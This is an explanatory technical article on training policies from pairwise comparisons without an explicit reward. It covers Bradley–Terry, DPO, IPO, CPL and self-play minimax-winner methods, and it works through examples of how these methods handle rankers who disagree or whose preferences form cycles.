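# Training policies from pairwise rankings without a reward function when the rankers disagree

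## Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a machine to behave well when nobody can write down a numerical measure of good behaviour. People, or models standing in for them, pick the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the machine learns from those picks. Researchers have used these methods on simulated robots, video games and large language models. They are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when applied to language models. The two main questions are how a comparison becomes a training signal and whose preferences prevail when the people comparing want different things.

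### Policies, trajectories and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action in its current state and moves to a new state. Its *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in each state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. For a language model, the policy is the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, and a trajectory is one complete answer.

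In the ordinary setting every action also brings a reward, a number r(s, a) that depends on the state s and the action a. The goal is a policy whose rewards add up to as much as possible on average. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, write this goal in its common discounted form:

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + … ]

Here π is the policy and E is the average over randomness in the policy's choices and in the environment. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the total.

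All of this assumes that somebody can supply r. In an arcade game, the score often works as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often leads to behaviour that earns a high total reward but isn't what anyone wanted. A person can demonstrate the task instead, but only if they can perform it, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's. Recognising good behaviour is much easier. Someone who can't do a backflip or define one in joint angles can still see which of two attempts is closer.

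Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. The experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Comparisons also avoid the problem that two people may score the same behavior differently because they use the scale differently.

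The drawback of comparisons is that a single one does not show how strongly a person prefers the chosen answer. Someone who slightly prefers one answer and someone whom the other answer would seriously harm both make the same choice. A training method therefore has to either infer the strength of preferences or ignore it.

### Preference functions and the Bradley–Terry model

A *ranker* is a person, group or model that compares two outputs or two trajectories, x and y. The *preference function* P(x, y) is the probability that the ranker prefers x to y. One of the two must win, so P(x, y) = 1 − P(y, x). For a group, P(x, y) is the share of members who prefer x.

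The *preference margin* is M(x, y) = P(x, y) − P(y, x), which ranges from −1 to 1. If 70 of 100 rankers prefer x to y, then P(x, y) = 0.7 and M(x, y) = 0.4. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses this scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts one half from P, so the same votes give a margin of 0.2.

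Neither definition requires x or y to have any worth of its own. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, adds that requirement. It assumes that every option has a score r, and that the scores fix the probabilities:

P(x, y) = exp r(x) / (exp r(x) + exp r(y))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(x) − r(y). If x has a score of 2 and y has a score of 1, then P(x, y) = exp 2 / (exp 2 + exp 1) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, because P depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

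If another option z has a score of 0, the model puts P(y, z) at 0.73 as well, and P(x, z) at 0.88 even if no ranker has ever compared x with z. This makes the model practical, since a few thousand comparisons can place a very large number of outputs on one scale. But this relies on the strong assumption that rankers' preferences fit such a scale, which can be false.

### The standard pipeline

Training from comparisons usually means turning them into rewards first. Christiano and colleagues run three processes in parallel: the policy acts and produces trajectories, a person compares pairs of short clips from those trajectories, and a neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give each clip a score that accounts for the person's choices. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplies new clips to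 compare. Fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same sequence for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. They then sample pairs of answers from it, and labellers mark the better answer in each pair. The reward model is trained to minimise a loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the labeller's choice. If the two answers score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller preferred the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the labeller preferred the other, and the less probable choice changes the scores more.

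The last phase trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model that training started from. The penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model scores accurately and stops the policy from settling on one high-scoring answer.

The pipeline works, but the reward model has drawbacks. Assmus and colleagues note that it is an additional network that takes up memory and computing power. Its scores also have no ground truth to check them against, and they may become inaccurate once the policy produces behaviour unlike the training data. They would treat such a model as a semi-quantitative evaluation tool rather than a perfect substitute for the true reward.

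### What "without a reward function" can mean

Researchers use this phrase for at least four different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

In the mildest sense, training without a reward function means that the true reward is hidden from the agent. Christiano and colleagues train agents without access to the reward function, but they fit a reward model and assume that the ranker's choices reflect some reward. Their benchmark tasks did have a true reward, which they withheld from the agent and used afterwards to measure its performance.

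A method can work without a reward model and still assume a reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the compared pairs. Comparing the policy's probability for an answer with the reference policy's gives a score for that answer, called an *implicit reward*. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. SP3O, by Assmus and colleagues, also trains no reward model, but its theory derives every preference from a hidden reward.

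Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), from Swamy and colleagues, does not assume that any scalar reward, meaning a fixed score for each trajectory, explains the rankers' choices. It needs only a preference function. SPO rewards each trajectory according to how often it beats others from the same policy, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises that win rate.

Finally, a method may use only the order in which each ranker places the outputs. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) do this in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* with a method called SDPO, which keeps each person's rankings separate. They allow that each ranker may have a reward function, but many reward functions fit the same order, so they look for changes to the policy that would be no loss under any of them.

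Methods described as training without a reward function may still assume that one underlies the preferences. This assumption matters in practice when preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Preferences that fit no reward

Suppose a robot can walk in three ways, and each way gets points for position, speed and stability, with 3 the best.

| Gait | Position | Speed | Stability |
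|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A ranker compares gaits on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever gait is better on two of the three. Gait a beats b on position and speed, b beats c on position and stability, and c beats a on speed and stability. A reward that agreed with these choices would need r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a), which is impossible because r(a) would have to be larger than itself. Preferences that form such a cycle are *intransitive*. Colaço Carr and colleagues trace the observation to a 1954 paper by Kenneth May. The cycle doesn't come from carelessness or noise, since the ranker applies one rule correctly every time.

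The same table also describes a disagreement if each column represents a person who cares only about that feature. The person who cares about position ranks the gaits a, b, c. The one who cares about speed ranks them c, a, b, and the one who cares about stability ranks them b, c, a. Each ranking is consistent, but in pairwise votes a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

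Fitting a reward model to these votes will still produce a score for each gait. If the data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three gaits the same score and predicts a 50% split in every pair, when the real split is 67% to 33%. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of a with b, at the same rates, the best fit becomes about 0.13 for a, 0 for c and −0.13 for b. A policy that maximises this reward will always choose a, only because a and b were compared more often, although two thirds of the rankers prefer c to a. Swamy and colleagues object to reward models for similar reasons. They argue that the model has to break the tie somehow, that noisy data break it arbitrarily, and that a tiny difference in scores can change the optimal policy completely.

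Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving exact ties aside, some reward scores every majority-preferred response above its rival if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The result does not depend on Bradley–Terry because it requires only that the scores be in the right order, whereas Bradley–Terry also requires the probabilities to match. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so no such reward exists exactly when some three responses form a cycle.

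Liu and colleagues took three responses, which can be ranked in six ways, and drew at random the share of the population holding each ranking. About 6% of the draws gave a cycle. When at least three labellers draw their rankings independently from the same random process, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This theorem also covers processes that favour some responses over others, provided that the weights stay within fixed bounds.

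These results concern hypothetical populations, and real labellers agree on a great deal, which should make cycles rarer. A cycle may also do no harm. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which three form a cycle but the fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53% of the vote, so there is still an obvious best answer. In their random model, such a winner becomes less likely as the number of responses grows, though with three labellers the probability falls only about as fast as one over the square root of the number of responses.

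Language models are a common, cheap substitute for human rankers. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) finds that their preferences are substantially intransitive in practice. Asking the model to compare answers on each criterion separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduces the cycles but does not eliminate them. This partly fits May's explanation, because combining several criteria into one verdict can produce cycles. The remaining cycles must come from inconsistency within a single criterion.

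### Conflict without a cycle

Disagreement among rankers can cause problems even when a reward function fits their votes exactly. If 60% of people prefer answer x to answer y, a Bradley–Terry model reproduces that split with a score difference of about 0.41. A policy that maximises the score without a regularisation penalty then always produces x, so the other 40% never get the answer they prefer. Swamy and colleagues describe the case of an even split, where a slight error in the fitted scores is enough to leave half the population unsatisfied.

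Ignoring the 40% who chose y is right if they misread the question, but if they want something else, it lets the majority overrule them. The fitted score is 0.41 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Farajzadeh and colleagues point out that many RLHF methods assume a single reward function behind everyone's rankings and treat the differences as noise.

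## Training a policy directly on preferred and rejected pairs

DPO (Rafailov et al.) replaces the standard pipeline's reward model and reinforcement learning with a single loss on the policy. Training does not require sampling new answers from the policy. The loss can be derived in a few lines of algebra, which also show where DPO's implicit reward comes from.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The reinforcement learning phase of the pipeline looks for the policy π that maximises

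E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here y is an answer drawn from the policy π, r(y) is its reward and π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. A larger regularisation strength β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The formulas omit the prompt because they hold for each prompt separately.

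Exactly one policy maximises this objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Under the optimal policy π*, the probability of each answer is proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective can be rearranged into β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

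Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible answer. But the formula can also run in the other direction, from the policy to the reward:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. If w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function, then

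P(w, l) = σ( β log( π*(w) / π_ref(w) ) − β log( π*(l) / π_ref(l) ) )

The right-hand side contains no reward, only the optimal policy and the reference. DPO puts the policy under training in place of π* and minimises minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − β log( π(l) / π_ref(l) ) )

Training starts with π equal to π_ref. Both log-ratios are then zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

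The gradient of this loss raises the log-probability of w and lowers that of l, both with weight β σ( r̂(l) − r̂(w) ), where r̂(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). The σ term is 0.5 at the start of training. It falls to 0.12 when r̂(w) exceeds r̂(l) by 2 and rises to 0.88 when r̂(l) exceeds r̂(w) by 2, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the weight is the same for every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. If a labeller rejected an answer because of one false sentence, DPO also lowers the log-probability of the true sentences, with the same weight.

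### The reward that remains

r̂ is the implicit reward. If the policy gives an answer a probability of 0.03 and the reference gives it 0.01, then at β = 0.1 the answer's implicit reward is 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such log-ratios can express every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. DPO can therefore represent the same range of rewards as a separate reward model.

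*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO does not rely on a reward model to score unfamiliar answers, but still turns pairwise preferences into scores for single answers. Like a reward model, DPO cannot represent a preference cycle.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in this pipeline, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to the classifier. In a second task, the models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. Human judges comparing DPO and PPO summaries chose DPO's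 58% of the time, though two judges agreed in only 65% of cases.

### Identity Preference Optimization

If every ranker prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite gap between the scores. The DPO optimum then gives B a probability of zero, however large β is, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy has no effect. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this fault in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to fix it.

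Small samples of labellers often agree unanimously even when the wider population doesn't. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen labellers will all pick A about half the time, and DPO then treats the preference as certain. The standard RLHF pipeline suffers less in practice because its reward network never reaches infinite scores, and this underfitting keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also shows that the two methods can have different optima. Its proof starts from the RLHF-optimal policy and widens the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, which lowers the DPO loss further when the condition for equivalence fails.

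Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues begin with a more general objective. The policy maximises the average of Ψ(P(y, y′)), minus the usual penalty. Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale: going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. IPO uses P itself, which cannot exceed 1. Its policy maximises the probability of beating an answer drawn from μ, minus the penalty. The resulting loss on a pair is

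L_IPO = ( log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − log( π(l) / π_ref(l) ) − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target of 1/(2β) is 5, so a pair reaches zero loss when training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. Past that point, IPO lowers the odds back toward the target, while DPO continues to raise them.

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, but *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) still writes it as reward maximisation, with an answer's win rate against the reference policy's outputs as the reward. This reward exists even when preferences form a cycle, but it depends on μ. Among the three gaits from the previous section, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. If μ is uniform, all three have a win rate of 50% and IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If half of μ's samples are b and a quarter each are a and c, the win rates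 become 54% for a, 50% for b and 46% for c. Starting from a uniform reference at β = 0.1, IPO then produces a policy that outputs a 48% of the time and c 21%, although most rankers prefer c to a.

The IPO experiments are very small. In one, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies over three options, using one comparison per pair, and the comparisons ranked the options consistently. DPO always converged on the top option, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. They left tests on language models to future work.

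The fixed target has its own drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO sets the same target for near-ties as for pairs where one answer is far better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the rejected answer more probable. At β = 0.1, zero loss has this result whenever the reference policy favoured the rejected answer by more than 148 to 1.

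### A 60/40 split under the two losses

Suppose that 60% of rankers prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The dataset contains many votes on this pair, and β is 0.1.

DPO's average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the votes, so the implicit rewards of A and B must differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, so the log-odds of A against B must be 0.405 / 0.1, or 4.05. The odds are then (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, about 57.7 to 1, and the policy produces A about 98.3% of the time. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model has the same optimum.

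In IPO, each vote for A sets a target of +5 for the log-odds, and each vote for B sets a target of −5. The squared error is lowest at the average target, 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. The odds are then e to 1, so the policy produces A about 73.1% of the time.

| Regularisation strength β | Share of A under DPO | Share of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 55.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 73.1% |
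| 0.05 | 99.97% | 88.1% |

The rankers contribute only one number to these results, the 0.6 share who preferred A. Nobody asked them how often B should appear. DPO divides the log-odds of that share by β, while IPO subtracts one half from the share and divides by β. The developer therefore determines how often the policy produces B, the response 40% of rankers preferred, by choosing the loss and β. DPO at β = 1 reproduces the vote shares only because the reference policy gives A and B equal probability.

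After a 60/40 vote, IPO with β = 0.025 puts 98.2% on A, almost exactly what DPO does with β = 0.1, so IPO is not inherently the fairer method. A deeper difference is how the two losses treat several pairs under the same β. At β = 1, DPO gives A 60% after a 60/40 vote and 100% after a unanimous one, while IPO gives A 52.5% and 62.2%.

The result also depends on the reference policy. If it had produced A only 10% of the time, DPO at β = 0.1 would raise that to 86.5%, but IPO would raise it only to 23.2%, so under IPO most users would still get the answer that the majority rejected.

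These figures also assume many votes per pair. With a single vote, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy approaches 100% for the answer that labeller chose, while IPO at β = 0.1 stops at 99.3%. A real network shares what it learns across similar prompts, so it will partly average over labellers who disagree, but the loss doesn't use information about which labeller ranked each pair. Methods that combine the rankings differently would produce other splits.

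### Contrastive Preference Learning for tasks with many steps

DPO treats a complete answer as a single choice, whereas a robot makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to this setting. Its method, CPL, compares short segments of behaviour and makes a different assumption about how people judge them.

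Earlier methods usually assumed that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Hejna and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal. If one segment moves towards the goal and another moves away, but neither reaches it, both have a total reward of zero. A person would still prefer the first. CPL therefore assumes that people judge by *regret*, which is how much worse each action is than what the best policy would have done. The idea comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which found that regret described a set of collected human preferences better than total reward did.

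The rest of the derivation resembles DPO's. CPL works within maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a policy receives a bonus, scaled by a temperature α, for keeping its actions random. Here, the negative regret of action a in state s equals α log π*(a | s), where π* is the optimal policy. The score of a segment is therefore the discounted sum of α log π(a | s) over its steps. CPL puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy to predict the labels.

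Suppose two segments have two steps each, with α = 1 and no discounting. If the policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected segment 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.20 and 0.05. The predicted probability of the label is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which segments have one step and start from the same state. They also prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if people judge by regret and the developer knows how heavily they discount the future.

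The main experiment used six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. Hejna and colleagues trained policies to roughly a 50% success rate, recorded 2,500 episodes from each and cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps. They used regret estimates from an expert policy with a 100% success rate, rather than human labellers, to decide each comparison. The strongest offline competitor, P-IQL, learned a reward model from the same comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning on the recorded data.

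CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policies received the positions of the arm and objects directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison. When the policies worked from images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks with dense comparisons, but with sparse comparisons the two performed about equally on most tasks. CPL took 10.2 hours to train from images and used 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million.

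The labels in this experiment follow the assumption CPL is based on, so the experiment is weak evidence about human judgement. Results with human labels were mixed. On simulated walking tasks with 100 or 500 human comparisons, CPL scored 109.1 against P-IQL's 88.6 on one dataset and 48.3 against 71.6 on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for the second dataset fitted the regret model badly because one person had produced them using a rule fixed in advance. On these tasks, CPL also needed a separate model to predict preferences between whole segments and supply extra labels.

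### Replacing the human labeller

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses CPL to train policies on comparisons from Gemini, Google's model for text and images. The method, PLARE, gives Gemini the first, middle and last frames of two segments, along with a task description such as "to open the drawer". Gemini describes and compares the two segments, and a second query turns its reply into a label. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about 10 hours.

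On four MetaWorld tasks, PLARE had an average success rate of 70.0%, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F, which trained a reward model on the same labels, and 51.9% for plain imitation of the recorded behaviour. Luu and colleagues chose the best training settings for PLARE on each task, which somewhat inflates its average. With one dropout rate (a setting that limits overfitting) for all tasks, the average would be 68.7%. If they had also kept the pairs that Gemini labelled as ties, it would be 65.7%, still higher than RL-VLM-F's.

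Gemini's labels were right in 69% to 81% of cases, depending on the task. CPL with correct labels averaged 78.3%, so the errors lowered the average by about eight percentage points. Because every comparison had a correct answer, this experiment tests the effect of labeling errors. It doesn't show how CPL would perform with rankers who want different things.

### Fixed datasets and fresh comparisons

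The basic forms of DPO, IPO and CPL are *offline* methods, meaning they learn from a fixed set of comparisons. As the policy changes during training, it begins to produce behaviour that those comparisons don't cover.

The 60/40 example shows the problem if the model can also give a third answer, C, that appears in no comparison. Minimising the DPO loss fixes the odds of A against B at 57.7 to 1 but doesn't constrain the probability of C. A policy with 88.5% on A, 1.5% on B and 10% on C has the same loss as one with 9.8% on A, 0.2% on B and 90% on C. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove the equivalent result for IPO, that infinitely many policies minimise the loss when the comparisons leave out an answer the reference policy can produce. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) concludes more generally that both losses control the ratio between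 the probabilities of two compared answers but don't keep either probability near its reference value. The DPO loss can even fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls faster.

CPL has the same weakness. Hejna and colleagues show that a policy can reach the lowest possible loss even if it assigns high probability to actions outside the dataset. To fix this, they multiply the rejected segment's score by a number below 1, so that policies that keep to recorded actions get a lower loss.

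These results show what the loss permits, but an actual training run may still produce a harmless policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained summarisation models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, even though PPO had also trained on additional unlabelled posts. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment tests new prompts more than drift away from the compared answers. In their dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training, and they left open whether the policy had begun to exploit its implicit reward.

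An obvious solution is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with their reward model. In *online DPO*, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a ranker picks one, and the DPO loss updates the policy before the next round. If the policy starts to favor C, C will soon appear in the comparisons and rankers can reject it. A ranker has to be available throughout training, so developers often use a language model. The standard RLHF pipeline falls between training on fixed comparisons and collecting new ones, because its reward model scores new answers but may have learned only from old comparisons.

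Fresh comparisons do not change the 60/40 result. The DPO loss on the pair is lowest at the same odds however often the policy produces A, so online DPO also ends at 98.3%. The online version of IPO, from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), compares each answer with the current policy instead of a fixed μ. With only two answers, A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.1 against any mixture of the two, so the result is again 73.1%. With three or more answers, the result can differ because the current policy changes during training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that treats training as a game between policies.

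### Recent uses

By July 2026 DPO had become textbook material, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents it as a stable form of supervised training. Recent research often uses these losses as components of larger methods. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds one version of its safety training on IPO, arguing that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the penalty for leaving the reference policy, whereas a preference probability cannot. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses CPL to learn control policies from recorded data under safety requirements. *Margin Adaptive DPO* partly returns to the older pipeline by using a reward model to control how strongly each pair counts.

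Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, train a single transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on many tasks. The transformer then adapts to a new task from a few comparisons without any change to its parameters. On simple choice problems, navigation and simulated robot control, they report results comparable to those of similar models trained with rewards. However, they generate the comparisons from a hidden reward using the Bradley–Terry model, so every task has one consistent standard of good behaviour.

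## Self-play, where a policy is rewarded for beating its own recent behaviour

IPO's result depends on μ, the fixed distribution that the policy's answers are compared against. Self-play replaces μ with the policy's own recent outputs, so the comparison changes as the policy does and nobody has to choose μ. SPO, by Swamy and colleagues, applies this idea to tasks with many steps. It is designed to find a compromise called the *minimax winner*, which exists even when preferences form a cycle.

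### The minimax winner

Two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces an output, and a ranker compares the two outputs. The first player's payoff is the margin of the first output over the second, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that margin, so the game is zero-sum.

Write M(p, q) for the average margin when policy p plays against policy q. A policy p is a minimax winner if

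M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every policy q

No policy then wins more than half of its comparisons with p. If both players use p, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The three gaits from earlier show why the policy may have to randomise. A robot that always uses gait a loses two thirds of its comparisons with c, and each of the other gaits has a similar weakness. But a robot that uses each gait a third of the time breaks even against all of them. Against a, for example, it wins half its comparisons when it draws a, a third when it draws b and two thirds when it draws c, which averages to half.

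A minimax winner exists whenever policies can be mixed. By the minimax theorem, the highest payoff v that the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. The players have the same options and opposite payoffs, so the second player can also guarantee v, which holds the first to −v. Hence v = −v, so v is zero. The policy that guarantees the first player zero is a minimax winner.

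For a cycle of three options, each option's share in the minimax winner is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose a beats b by 0.4, while every ranker prefers b to c and c to a. The shares of a, b and c are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.4, so the winner produces a and b each 5/12 of the time, and c 1/6 of the time.

Swamy and colleagues use these preferences to prove that standard RLHF and DPO do not find the minimax winner in general. When every pair is compared equally often, each option's win rates against the other two sum to 1.3 for b, 1.0 for c and 0.7 for a, and the Bradley–Terry scores follow that order. Starting from a uniform reference policy, both methods therefore make a the least likely option at every β, although the minimax winner gives a and b equal probability.

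When a reward function fits the preferences and one option is best, the minimax winner always chooses that option. In the 60/40 example it always chooses A, so it does not protect the minority.

### Why one player is enough

Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy trained against itself can find the equilibrium. This avoids training two policies against each other, which is often unstable with neural networks and requires keeping two models in memory.

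Suppose two learners start with the same policy and use the same update rule. In round t, the first updates its policy p to raise M(p, q_t), its margin over the second learner's current policy q_t. The second updates its policy q to lower M(p_t, q), where p_t is the first learner's current policy. Swapping the two policies reverses the sign of the margin, so M(p_t, q) = −M(q, p_t). Lowering M(p_t, q) therefore raises M(q, p_t), the second learner's margin over the first.

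If p_t and q_t are identical, the two learners face the same objective, so the same update rule gives both the same new policy. Since they start with identical policies, they remain identical in every round, and the second learner is redundant. This also holds for a randomized update rule if both learners use the same random numbers.

### Regret and the guarantee

A learner's *regret* over T rounds, Reg(T), is the total reward that the best single fixed policy in hindsight would have earned, minus what the learner actually earned. In a no-regret algorithm, the average regret Reg(T)/T approaches zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

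In self-play, the learner scores zero in every round, because a policy's margin against itself is zero. A fixed policy p* would have scored M(p*, p₁) + … + M(p*, p_T). That sum is T times the margin of p* over the *average policy*, which picks one of the T policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. The average regret is therefore the largest margin of any policy over the average policy. If it is 0.05, no policy wins more than 52.5% of its comparisons with the average policy.

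Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy is within 2Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner. The factor of two appears because the usual measure of distance from equilibrium adds up what each player could gain by switching.

They also give a bound for a version that keeps separate action probabilities for every possible history. With H steps per episode and |A| actions to choose from, the distance after T rounds is at most 8H√(log|A| / T). For one step and three actions, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 7,000 rounds. For 1,000 steps, it takes a million times as many. This is a worst case. When one policy clearly beats all others, the error can shrink in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors.

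### SPO step by step

The practical version of SPO replaces these exact calculations with samples:

1. Fill a queue with B trajectories from the starting policy.
2. Sample one new trajectory from the current policy.
3. Compare it with every trajectory in the queue and take the average margin as its reward.
4. Divide the reward by the number of steps, H, and assign an equal share to every step.
5. Update the policy on these rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO or soft actor-critic.
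6. Drop the oldest trajectory from the queue and add the new one.
7. Repeat from step 2. At the end, return the policy that did best on validation data.

The queue typically holds 10 to 100 trajectories. Suppose it holds 10, and a new trajectory beats seven of them and loses to three. Its reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, each step receives 0.0004.

Splitting the reward equally does not change which policies are optimal, because the shares add up to the original reward. Swamy and colleagues found that splitting it this way sped up learning significantly. But a step in which the robot stumbles receives as much credit as the step in which it recovers, so the algorithm has to compare many trajectories to tell them apart.

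To see how the reward changes a policy, suppose the robot chooses one of the three gaits per episode and the queue contains the gaits in the same proportions as the current policy. Gait a beats b and loses to c, each by a margin of a third, so when b and c have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, a's reward is (0.3 − 0.2)/3 = 0.033. The update is *Hedge*, a standard no-regret rule that multiplies each probability by exp(η × reward), with step size η = 1 here, and rescales the results to add up to one.

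| Gait | Current probability | Reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.033 | 51.6% |
| b | 30% | −0.100 | 27.1% |
| c | 20% | 0.067 | 21.3% |

Gait c has the highest reward because it beats a, the most common gait. As c becomes common, its reward will fall and b's will rise. Under a fixed reward model, these rewards would not change, because a gait's score does not depend on what the policy currently does.

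### Experiments against a reward model

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a baseline that kept refitting a Bradley–Terry reward model throughout training. Both methods could request new comparisons at any time and used the same kind of reinforcement learning algorithm. The baseline was therefore stronger than a pipeline that fits its reward model once. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently made the baseline worse.

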